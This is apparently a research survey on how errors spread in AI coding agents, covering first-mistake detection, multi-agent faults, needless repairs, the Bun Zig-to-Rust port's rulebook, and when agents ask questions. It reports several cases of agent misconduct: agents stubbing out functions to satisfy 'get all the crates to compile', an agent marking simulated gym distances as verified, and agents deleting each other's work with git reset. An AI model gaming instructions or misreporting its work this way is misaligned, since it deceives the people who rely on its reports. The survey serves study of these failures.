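If one early mistake causes the rest, a model that can find it would be useful. Rahman and colleagues gave failed runs to six large models and asked each to identify the first mistake. On software engineering runs, the share of exact answers ranged from 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 did best, at 32.3%. The models often came close. On the software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

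The models were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but GPT-5.5 tended to flag too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 too few. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, called Scout, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. Scout has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It first learned from worked analyses of the runs, then practised on its own and received a reward for correct labels. Most steps in a run are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from labelling every step correct. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps would have given that strategy half marks. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied the two accuracies,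 so the strategy earned nothing for its step labels.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the large models did. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On terminal tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the best of three leading agents making a single attempt. On 500 bug reports, the success rate rose only slightly, from 76.8% to 78.0%.

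Choosing among attempts can help only if at least one of them is right, so even a perfect verifier can't help if the agent misreads the bare numbers in every attempt. Scout also reads only the record of the run, so it would miss the comment about seconds, as would the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's error can reach the others through messages or a shared plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, and in 88 of them they could measure in steps how far such an error travelled. In those 88 runs, the fault typically began 18% of the way through, and the wrong final answer came a further 67% of the run later. That gap was a median of 5.5 steps because many of the runs were short. Their definitions lengthen this gap somewhat, since they count from the earliest fault to the final output.

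The most common failure began when one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. Such a run usually ends in one wrong answer that several agents have accepted. If a manager agent told 40 subagents that bare timeouts were already in milliseconds, and each subagent had to handle one, the same kind of handoff would produce 40 identical errors.

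Agents acted on the evidence against the error in only seven of the 68 runs that contained it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which sometimes state a conflict in their reasoning and then act as if they had settled it. The agent with the timeouts had not opened the file with the comment, so better use of its context would not have helped.

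An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but this never led to a full repair. The usual response was a new plan or another attempt. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Going back to an earlier state would have fixed the problem in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agents would have repeated it after going back.

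Claude also judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Both this figure and the 35 are estimates from reading the runs. Telling only the manager agent about an error may not fix it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* recommends sending the result of an outside check directly to the subagents instead of letting it stop at the manager.

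### Losing the right answer

An agent can also find the right fix and then undo it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 39.7% of them, the agent abandoned or broke its own earlier progress, a failure the paper calls coherence collapse.

Most of these runs (266) counted because the agent had edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. That is weak evidence that the agent lost a working solution, since all the discarded edits may have been wrong. In the other 97, an earlier edit overlapped substantially with the developers' fix and a later edit overwrote or damaged it. The earlier edit matched the fix exactly or nearly exactly in only 30 of the 97, and in five of those it was identical to the developers' patch. All five passed the tests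 when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

They suggest saving a version of the code whenever it passes the project's existing tests. The five cases show that a saved version can rescue a run, but Kim and colleagues picked them by comparing edits with the known fix, which an agent doesn't have during a run. Saving versions would not help with the timeouts, because the code with 40 wrong values passes every test. The two failures are almost opposites, because one agent loses a correct solution and the other keeps a bad decision.

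### Repairing code that works

Sometimes an agent introduces an error while looking for bugs in correct work. For example, an agent checking a finished batch might find a correct `timeout=30000`, read the value as seconds instead of milliseconds, decide that it is far too long and change it to 30. On the next pass, it might decide that 30 milliseconds is too short and change it back.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) report similar loops in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly look for bugs in short C++ programs and fix one at a time, without seeing their earlier changes. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini broke the code in 29% of the turns where it was correct and repaired it in only 6% of the turns where it was broken. Many runs ended with the model adding and removing the same changes indefinitely.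 Gemini broke working code less often, in 17% of turns, when it rewrote the whole file at once.

The needless changes seem to come from a general tendency to see bugs rather than from one decision. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that tracked the model's assessment of whether the code had a bug. Suppressing it stopped the model from editing, which left both correct and broken programs unchanged.

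Larger and newer models also make needless repairs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of Mehta's test, using 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed the code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When the instructions told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone, it correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it to reproduce the bug first, without mentioning the option to leave the code alone, lowered the rate to 47.5%. But giving the model that option also made it more likely to leave the code alone when an earlier patch was incomplete and the code still needed work. It did so in 93.6% of those cases, up from 77.3%.

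Agents may make unnecessary changes partly because the request implies a problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents asked to review sound pull requests and fix any problems nearly always changed something. Agents that worked from a checker's findings stopped when it found nothing, though their instructions also differed. Agents seem more restrained when there is a real bug to fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs and found that about 11% of the code in an average patch was unnecessary. On one of its two benchmarks, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than human developers did.

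### Sound changes that clash

Changes that each look fine can also fail as a set. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, David Heinemeier Hansson, chief technology officer of the software company 37signals, describes an example. Around February 2026, the company was finishing a new version of its product Basecamp and let its designers build features with coding agents. He recalls that many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Staff then cleaned up the code by hand. He adds that things are "quite different now".

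This account is one person's brief recollection and gives no examples of the changes. The designers also chose what to build, so the agents were not solely responsible. But the failure in the account is nearly the reverse of the 40 timeouts, which are consistent with each other but all wrong. At 37signals, a reviewer could approve each change and still miss the problem, because it lay in how the changes fitted together.

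In this table, the last column gives the effect of correcting the first error, either during the run or afterwards.

| Failure | What links the errors | What the finished work looks like | Effect of correcting the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform wrong decision | One decision that the agent reuses | The same mistake wherever the case recurs | During the run, prevents the rest; afterwards, shows where to look |
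| Independent slips | Nothing | Scattered, unrelated mistakes | Fixes only that slip |
| Cascade | Each error causes a different one | Varied mistakes, often with a normal-looking last step | During the run, can prevent the rest; afterwards, each needs its own repair |
| Error passed between agents | A false belief in messages or a shared plan | Usually one wrong answer that several agents accepted | Works only if it reaches every agent that holds the belief |
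| Lost solution | A later edit destroys an earlier one | A wrong patch, with the right one only in the record | Restoring the earlier version recovers the solution |
| Needless repair | A readiness to see bugs | Unnecessary changes to working code | Undoes one change, but the agent may make another |
| Clashing changes | No common design | Parts that make sense alone but not together | No single first error to correct |

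## Written rules in large code migrations

The repetition that spreads a wrong decision can also be useful. When a team moves a program from one programming language to another, the same questions come up in hundreds or thousands of places. The team can answer each question once, in a rulebook that every agent receives. Agents then apply that answer in every file the rule covers, even if it is wrong.

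For the timeouts, a rulebook might include the line "a timeout with no unit is in seconds, so multiply it by 1,000". All 40 calls would then be converted correctly, even if 40 separate subagents handled them. A rulebook is a channel, like a conversation or a note, but it is written deliberately and can be checked before the work begins.

### The rulebook for the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented example. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The port covered 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. It took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000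 at Anthropic's standard prices.

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour. Before any agent wrote code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, PORTING.md. Anthropic, in its guide to code migrations, describes this step as forming a policy for each area of ambiguity. Eight subagents then reviewed for eight kinds of common failure.

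A general guide could not settle some questions about memory. A Zig programmer decides when to release each piece of memory, and the code may not show which part of the program must release it. Rust requires each reference to a piece of memory to have a lifetime, the period during which the reference is valid. The right lifetime can depend on code in several other files, which an agent translating a single file may never open.

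Sumner therefore had agents examine every field of every data structure in the Zig code and trace how the program used it. They proposed lifetimes for the difficult fields, and two reviewing agents checked each proposal. The results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, for the translating agents to use. Another round of review checked for conflicts between the table and the porting guide, and Sumner read both.

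The table deals with unread evidence by collecting it before the translation starts. For the timeouts, an agent could search the whole repository for the unit of each bare number and list the results, which would probably include the comment about seconds. A wrong entry in such a table does less damage than a wrong line in the porting guide, because the entry covers one field or one call, while the line can affect every file that contains the pattern.

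During the translation, one agent wrote each new file and two others reviewed it against the original Zig, the guide and the table. Comparing a file with the guide shows where the first agent departed from a rule, but not whether the rule itself is wrong. A reviewer can catch a wrong rule only by noticing that the new code behaves differently from the Zig.

### Three files before 1,448

Sumner first tried the process on three files. He says one agent translated each file, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Anthropic instead says one agent translated three files using the rulebook, a second translated three files "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third used the differences to write new rules. Sumner may have done both.

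According to Anthropic, the trial caught two critical issues that would have caused many problems across all 1,448 files. Neither account names them, so they could have been wrong rules, missing rules or faults in the process. Anthropic recommends throwing away the trial translations because their purpose is to improve the rules.

A sensible way to test a rulebook is to compare a translation that follows it with one made without it. If the two versions handle the same pattern differently, someone has to decide which is right. But the comparison exposes a mistaken rule only if the unguided agent reads the pattern correctly, and Mehta's repeated runs suggest that a model can misread a pattern the same way each time it starts afresh.

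A trial also tests only the rules that its files need. If a pattern occurs in one file in ten, three files chosen at random have a 27% chance of including it (1 − 0.9³). A 90% chance requires 22 files, or about 230 if the pattern occurs in one file in a hundred. A team can do better by choosing files with difficult patterns, but only patterns it already knows about.

Some problems arise only when many agents work together, so a trial with a handful of agents might never show that a rule is missing. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside every uncommitted change in a folder. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores those changes, and then came a `git reset HEAD --hard`, which deletes them. The agents were interfering with one another's work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule banning these commands and any other Git command that did not commit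 a specific file.

### Getting all the crates to compile

None of the translated code worked at first. Sumner had divided it into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. In the next stage, agents went through the errors crate by crate, again with two reviewers for each set of changes.

The instruction for this stage was "let's get all the crates to compile". Claude interpreted it as permission to stub out the functions that failed, replacing their code with placeholders that compile but don't do the work. Stubs satisfy the literal instruction but conflict with the purpose of the port, which was to keep Bun's behaviour, so the agents had a reason to reject that reading.

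Claude also began writing long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner then added a rule for the reviewing agents that if a workaround needs a paragraph-long comment to justify it, the code is wrong and an agent must fix it. He reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

The rule identifies stubs only indirectly, by the long comments that happened to accompany them, so it would miss a stub with a short comment or none. The test suite, which Sumner ran later, was a second safeguard, because any test that needed a stubbed function's result would fail.

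Sumner doesn't say how many stubs there were or how the misreading spread. Agents may have copied one another's stubs from the shared code, or many may have misread the same instruction separately. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because every agent received that instruction and most worked in their own contexts. This case would then resemble the 40 subagents that each misread a bare number. Correcting one agent would have changed little, but a rule given to all the reviewers applied to the whole port.

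### Regressions after the merge

Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, the same tests could run against both versions of Bun. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in behaviour that used to work, and the team has fixed all of them.

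Sumner writes that most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. His post describes four in detail. The last column of this table gives a judgement about whether a translation rule shared by many files caused each one.

| What went wrong for users | Cause | Shared wrong rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Live reloading broke for some React projects | Rust removed a necessary step from release builds because it was inside an assertion | Probably |
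| Package names gained a stray letter, such as "oxfmtr" for "oxfmt" | The Rust code processed colour markers after inserting the name, while Zig had done so before | Probably |
| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | The replacement for a Zig helper function stopped the program where the original ignored the last byte | Possibly |
| Bun crashed on projects with very many long filenames | The port used a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048 | No |

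An assertion checks a condition the programmer believes is always true. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression inside it. Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to the records that the development server uses for live reloading. After the move to Rust, debug builds still added the file, but release builds silently skipped that step.

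The porting guide may have caused this. An unofficial analysis of the port by michaellady (2026), *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, includes what appears to be a copy of the guide, with a rule to translate `bun.assert(x)` as `debug_assert!(x)`. That rule works only for assertions without side effects. If the agents followed this version, the regression happened because the rule was too broad, and any other assertion with a side effect would have had the same fault. Sumner doesn't report whether there were others.

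Another line in the copy, an instruction to use Rust's `format_args!` when translating printing functions, may explain the stray letters. That works for a function that only prints its text, but Bun's function also replaced markers such as `<r>` with colour codes. The Rust version received the text with the package name already inserted, so it could treat characters next to the name as part of a marker. The fault was in one shared function, which the team turned into a macro so that the markers could be processed before the name was inserted. Both links to the guide are tentative, since the copy may differ from the version the agents used when they translated these files.

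The odd-byte crash could have affected any code that used the old helper function, but Sumner describes only one place where it did. The placeholder was a single wrong number, like a shared setting that controls 40 timeouts. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

That leaves 15 regressions with too little public detail to sort. We can't tell from Sumner's remark about similar-looking code how many shared a rule, because agents can make the same type of mistake in many separate decisions. The 19 may include several groups with a common cause, or hardly any beyond the two likely cases.

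A rule to match the original also carries over the original's mistakes. In June, an automated reviewer found several of these in Sumner (2026), *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*, a pull request that cleaned up the port. For example, the code that reads the CSS `font` property contained an inverted condition, so it rejected some valid styles. According to a comment beside it, the condition was "preserved verbatim" from the Zig code and was probably a bug there too. The port was meant to keep Bun's behaviour, so copying the bug followed the rule, but users would want it fixed.

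Most of this evidence comes from a company that sells the agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* covers the port independently but quotes Sumner's account at length. Sumner quotes an engineer at Prisma, a database tools company, who tested the Rust version on memory leaks and on a connection failure that had troubled Prisma, and found that it handled them "perfectly". Prisma then launched a public beta on the new version. This supports the claim that the port works in practice, but doesn't show how well the rulebook prevented repeated errors.

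### Three full runs

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, tested a rulebook on a whole program. Over a weekend, he used hundreds of agents to turn an internal Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. According to Anthropic, he ran the migration from start to finish, revised the rules and the process, and ran it again, discarding the output until the third run.

Krieger's port changed the structure of the program, so its rulebook was a design document and the new files didn't correspond line by line to the old ones. The Bun trial's method of comparing two translations of the same file therefore could not be used. For such a project, Anthropic recommends having agents look for flaws in the design document, then running the whole migration once and discarding the result.

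A full run covers every pattern in the program, including those that occur in only one file. It can also reveal rules that work separately but clash when agents combine the parts. Throwing away the output also prevents agents in the second run from using wrong code from the first as an example. Only the rulebook, the process and whatever Krieger learned carry over. A wrong rule that nobody notices would still survive all three runs.

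Krieger had no test suite that could run on both the Python and TypeScript versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks through each and compared the results. Krieger treated any difference as a bug, and agents worked on the failures until all seven tasks matched. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran them on four successive nights, fixing what failed. Anthropic says these tests caught small problems that a list of tasks would have missed, but it doesn't say which rules Krieger changed between runs or what errors those changes removed.

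Repeating a whole migration is practical only if a run is cheap enough. The main part of Krieger's port used 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Bun port used 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 690 million of output, so running it three times would have cost far more.

### Amending a rule and regenerating the files

Anthropic summarises its method as fixing the process that produced the code instead of the code itself. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, someone adds a sentence to the rulebook and has agents retranslate the affected files. Anthropic also advises tracing a failure that recurs across many tests to the rule behind it, amending that rule, and regenerating only the files it affected.

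Suppose the rulebook told agents to leave bare timeouts unchanged, and a test on the real network exposes one of the 40 resulting errors. The maintainer corrects the rule, restores the 40 calls to their old form and asks the agents to update them again. The corrected rule also prevents the same error in files the agents haven't reached.

In Anthropic's method, a script identifies the remaining work by checking which translated files exist on disk. Deleting a file's translation should therefore be enough to have it regenerated, but deciding which translations to delete is harder.

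If a rule concerns a specific piece of syntax, a search can find the places it affects. To change the rule for assertions, for example, somebody could search the Zig code for every `assert`. But no simple search will find every place where an agent applied a rule that depends on judgement, such as "use a default value if the caller can tolerate one". Anthropic has reviewers cite the relevant rule whenever they find a violation. Those citations show where agents broke a rule, but if the rule is wrong, the files that need attention are those where agents followed it, and reviewers may have reported nothing there. A team that expects to regenerate files would need each agent to record the rules it used, including those nobody questioned.

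Even a complete record of which files used a rule can miss files that an amended rule affects, because the new rule may cover more cases. Suppose the old rule applied to timeouts written as bare numbers, and the new one also applies to timeouts stored in a variable called `delay`. Files that only have timeouts in `delay` never used the old rule, so they won't be in the record. If nobody can work out which files are affected, the safe choice is to regenerate every file, as Krieger did.

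Regeneration also overwrites later edits. A colleague might set one of the 40 timeouts to 60,000 by hand because one server is unusually slow. If an agent then regenerates that call from the old code, the timeout goes back to 30,000. The colleague could prevent this by adding the exception to the rulebook, but people often don't write down urgent repairs.

In the Bun port, such edits accumulated quickly. Agents had to fix thousands of compiler errors and failing tests before the merge. In the June clean-up, they worked through 2,327 markers that flagged unfinished or doubtful parts of the translation. Sumner counts about 495 of these as real code fixes or completed checks. The pull request changed 1,025 files and removed the remaining references to Zig from the comments, on the grounds that Bun was now a standalone Rust program.

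Translating one of those files from Zig again would discard its later repairs. At this stage, the practical way to correct a wrong rule is to search the Rust code for what the rule produced and edit it there. Sumner's published fix for the odd-byte crash, for example, drops the extra byte before the conversion. Translating files again is therefore most useful early in a migration, before other work depends on them.

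Regenerating a file can also introduce new mistakes, because a model may write different code each time. If each new translation had a 2% chance of a new mistake, regenerating 145 files to correct one rule would add about three. All the tests for those files therefore need to run again, including those unrelated to the amended rule.

### A specification for 189 files

A written specification can play the same role in a large change to an existing program. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a change to a code editor extension with 717,725 lines of code. Users send requests to an AI agent from a panel in the extension, and closing the panel used to stop the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue in the background, so that a user who reopened the panel would find the response still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of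 the code depended on the panel staying open.

The agent, AICode, used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. It first wrote a specification of the change, which Abenhaïm skimmed. In 14 further sessions, the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160 as the agent discovered parts of the program that it had missed. When the agent found nothing to correct in the fourteenth session, Abenhaïm froze the specification and had the agent write the code.

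The agent then checked the code against the frozen specification in 17 sessions and made 116 corrections. It stopped after finding nothing in two sessions in a row. The full change covered 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. No person reviewed the code, and nobody ran the program until these checks were complete.

Abenhaïm reports no bugs on the first manual run or in about thirty later sessions of use. A large older test suite also passed, but none of its tests covered the new behaviour. The agent wrote new tests as it worked, but if it misunderstood a requirement, its tests could contain the same mistake.

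The two rounds of checking catch different errors. Comparing the specification with the existing code can expose a false belief about that code. In the timeout example, a session making this comparison might open the file with the comment and correct the unit before any edit. Once Abenhaïm had frozen the specification, the later sessions looked for departures from it. If the specification had contained a wrong decision, the agent could have implemented that decision everywhere and still passed all 17 checks.

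Another reason for caution is that the number of problems found dropped suddenly to zero. The last four sessions on the specification found 7, 9, 8 and 0 problems, and the last three on the code found 10, 0 and 0. The agent may have fixed everything, or it may no longer have been able to see what was wrong. Each check used a new session of the same agent, so a misreading that its model makes every time could have passed all 31 checks.

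The example also only loosely resembles a repeated wrong decision, because the 189 files needed many different changes. It is a single case with no comparison, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. The company has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, but not the source code. Anyone can download the finished program and test the new behaviour.

Some rules in this project also apply well beyond the one change. AICode works under standing instructions of about 250,000 characters, including hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm added after seeing the agent fail. Abenhaïm compares this with a 12-week project by Davis and colleagues, who turned recurring agent failures into documentation, automatic checks and tools that grew to 1.16 million lines. A wrong rule in an agent's standing instructions can affect every later task until somebody removes it, whereas a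 rule in a migration guide stops mattering when the migration ends.

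## When an agent should ask, flag or proceed

A rulebook settles only the ambiguous cases that somebody foresaw. When an agent meets one that nobody foresaw, like the bare 30 at change 12, it has to deal with the case itself. Suppose it notices that the number could be in seconds or milliseconds. It can respond in four ways:

1. Ask and wait. The agent makes no more changes until somebody answers.
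2. Ask and continue with other work. It sends the question, leaves the bare numbers for later, and converts the calls whose unit is clear.
3. Proceed and flag the choice. It treats the number as milliseconds and records this where a person will see it, such as the top of the pull request description.
4. Proceed silently. It treats the number as milliseconds and reports only that it has updated 400 calls.

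The agent in the timeout example proceeded without flagging the ambiguity. Its report was accurate, but readers couldn't tell that there had been a choice. An agent that never notices the ambiguity leaves the same kind of report, and no rule about asking can help it, because it doesn't see that the rule applies.

An agent that notices the unit is unclear should first look for the answer. Searching the repository for "timeout" takes seconds and might turn up the comment that gives the unit. The agent should consider asking only if the search fails.

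### Comparing the wait with the repair

Asking pays when the cost of waiting for an answer is less than

q × n × c

where q is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, n is the number of places it affects, and c is the cost of repairing one place. The product is the average repair cost if the agent guesses.

Suppose the agent's guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, each place takes 15 minutes to find, correct and test if it is wrong, and an answer takes an hour to arrive. The expected repair time is then 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes per place, which adds up to an hour at 20 places. The agent should therefore ask about the 40 timeouts, where the expected repair time is two hours, but guess if there is only one.

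The answer depends heavily on c. If a maintainer can search for all 40 bare numbers and correct them in four hours, each repair takes 6 minutes. The average total repair time then falls to 48 minutes, and the rule narrowly favours guessing.

Whether to ask depends even more on how long the answer will take. If the user is asleep and will answer in eight hours, stopping to wait is worthwhile only for more than 160 places. But the agent rarely has to stop, because the 360 clear calls don't depend on the answer. If it works on those in the meantime, the question takes only the user's time. If that is five minutes, asking is worthwhile for two or more places. This works less well when most of the remaining work depends on the answer, as it would if the agent didn't know which database the program should use.

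These figures also assume that the agent asks once about all the bare numbers. Asking at each of the 40 places would interrupt the user 40 times for the same information.

### One line to change

The agent can also make a wrong guess easier to fix. It could write `30 * BARE_TIMEOUT_UNIT` in each call instead of a bare 30, and define `BARE_TIMEOUT_UNIT = 1` in one file, with a comment that nobody has confirmed the unit. If the numbers turn out to be in seconds, changing the 1 to 1,000 corrects all 40 calls.

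The table uses the same 20% chance of a wrong reading. It assumes that finding, changing and testing the constant takes 15 minutes, plus ten seconds to look at each call that uses it.

| Places affected | Average repair cost, a number in each call | Average repair cost, one shared constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| 400 | 20 hours | 16 minutes |

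With the constant, waiting an hour is not worth it even for 400 calls. The constant also lets a reviewer see the choice on one named line in the diff, which 40 unchanged numbers would not do.

A shared constant works only if one value or one function can express the choice. A rule such as "use a default value if the caller can tolerate one" produces different code in each place, so there is no single line to change later. A shared constant also requires all 40 numbers to have the same unit. If five were in milliseconds, changing the 1 to 1,000 would break those five.

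### Harm before discovery

The rule counts only the work of repair. Between the merge and the repair, the wrong timeouts also make real calls fail, and that harm can far outweigh the work of editing the code. If H is this harm, measured in hours of work, asking is worthwhile when the wait is shorter than q × (n × c + H). With the same figures as before, a question about a single call is worth an hour's wait once H exceeds 4.75 hours. Failures in a call that charges customers' cards could easily do that much harm.

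The constant doesn't reduce this harm much, because it only makes the repair faster. A flag can help people find the problem sooner, since someone investigating failed calls who sees the words "unit unconfirmed" has a good idea where to look.

### An agent that doesn't know q or n

At change 12, the agent has encountered only the first of 40 calls that pass a bare number. It can find the rest by searching, because they share a recognisable form. When a case depends on judgement, there may be nothing to search for, and the agent has to guess how often it will recur.

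Dividing the work can hide n completely. If 40 subagents each receive one bare number, each expects an average repair time of 3 minutes and reasonably guesses, but the average total is two hours. Because the subagents are copies of one model, they will probably all guess the same way and be either all right or all wrong. Only the agent that assigns the work can see the total, so it should make the comparison itself or have its subagents report ambiguous cases to it before they edit anything.

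The chance of being wrong, q, is harder to estimate, but the agent needs only a rough figure. If a wrong guess would need repairs in 40 places, at a quarter of an hour each, and asking means an hour's wait, then asking saves time on average when q is above 10%. An agent that writes "probably milliseconds" in its reasoning presumably has a q above that.

One way to estimate q is to compare several attempts. ClarifyGPT, which *CONTRA* (2026) uses for comparison, has a model write several programs from the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, it generates a question for the user. Disagreement is good evidence that a request is ambiguous, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is clear. Suppose a model reads a 30 with no unit as milliseconds 19 times in 20, and that reading is wrong. Ten attempts will all make this mistake about 60% of the time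 (0.95¹⁰), and the method will then generate no question.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains an informal version of the cost rule. A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble a question would cause the user. It should first try to fill the gap from files, searches and other context, and ask only if it is still uncertain. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should normally make an attempt and tell the user what information would improve the result. Where possible, it should ask and continue with preliminary work at the same time.

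In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model to translate a short Python function into JavaScript and reply with only valid code. The function reads a file, and how JavaScript does that depends on where it runs. In the approved reply, the model assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, and says so in a comment above the code. Asking "What runtime environment will the code be executed in?" instead counts as a violation.

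That is the third response, and it also fits the cost rule when the assumption affects only one function, because the developer sees the comment at once and can ask for another version. If the agent carried the same assumption through 400 files, undoing it would take much more work, so the same reasoning would favour asking first.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree in advance on a scope of autonomy, which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. Any subagents must work within the same scope. Within it, the model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones it can reverse itself. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them. The shared constant applies the same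 idea to code.

OpenAI also ranks the sources of a model's instructions and gives the model's own earlier messages no authority. An agent following this ranking shouldn't treat its interpretation at change 12 as something the user has confirmed, even after repeating it 30 times.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the document was revised in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The summaries of those revisions don't mention the advice on when to ask, although the August revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

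Written guidance is evidence of what a developer wants, but experiments are a better guide to what agents do, because models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic uses its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, directly in training, but also warns in the preface that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

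### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a task is ambiguous or incomplete. It used 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a report from access logs, each written in seven versions. One version had all the information, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

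In three of the harnesses, including Codex, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete information. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The harness made more difference than the model, though mostly because of NullClaw. A team whose agents guess too often might therefore reduce guessing more by changing the harness or its instructions than by switching models.

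Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness with complete information. The table gives the averages over all models and harnesses.

| Information in the task | Finished the work | Finished it within the constraints | Estimate for the previous column if questions had been answered |
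|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row most resembles the timeouts. When the constraints were left out, agents finished the work as often as with complete information, but every finished run broke a constraint. A missing goal, by contrast, tends to leave the work visibly unfinished.

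The estimate in that row is so low because agents hardly ever asked questions. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of runs. This may not be entirely the agents' fault, since a request that omits a constraint may give no sign that one exists. But some constraints concerned access to protected information or credentials, and a careful agent might have asked before opening those even without such a sign.

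The estimates for the other rows are probably somewhat high, because they assume that each answer would have supplied all the missing information. Even so, they change the ranking of the harnesses. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, NullClaw was 2.3 points behind Codex in the actual runs but 6.4 points ahead in the estimates. A benchmark in which nobody replies can make the system that asks more questions look worse.

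These rates come from tests that limited each run to five minutes. They don't measure how often agents ask questions when programmers use them at work.

### What an answer is worth

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents underspecified versions of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and let them ask a simulated user questions. The same models performed up to 74% better with this interaction than without it.

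*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks were based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a GPT-5.6 Luna agent that had the full requirements. A second GPT-5.6 Luna agent checked each reply for accuracy before the coding agent received it. Once the coding agent had no more questions, it had to build the software without further help.

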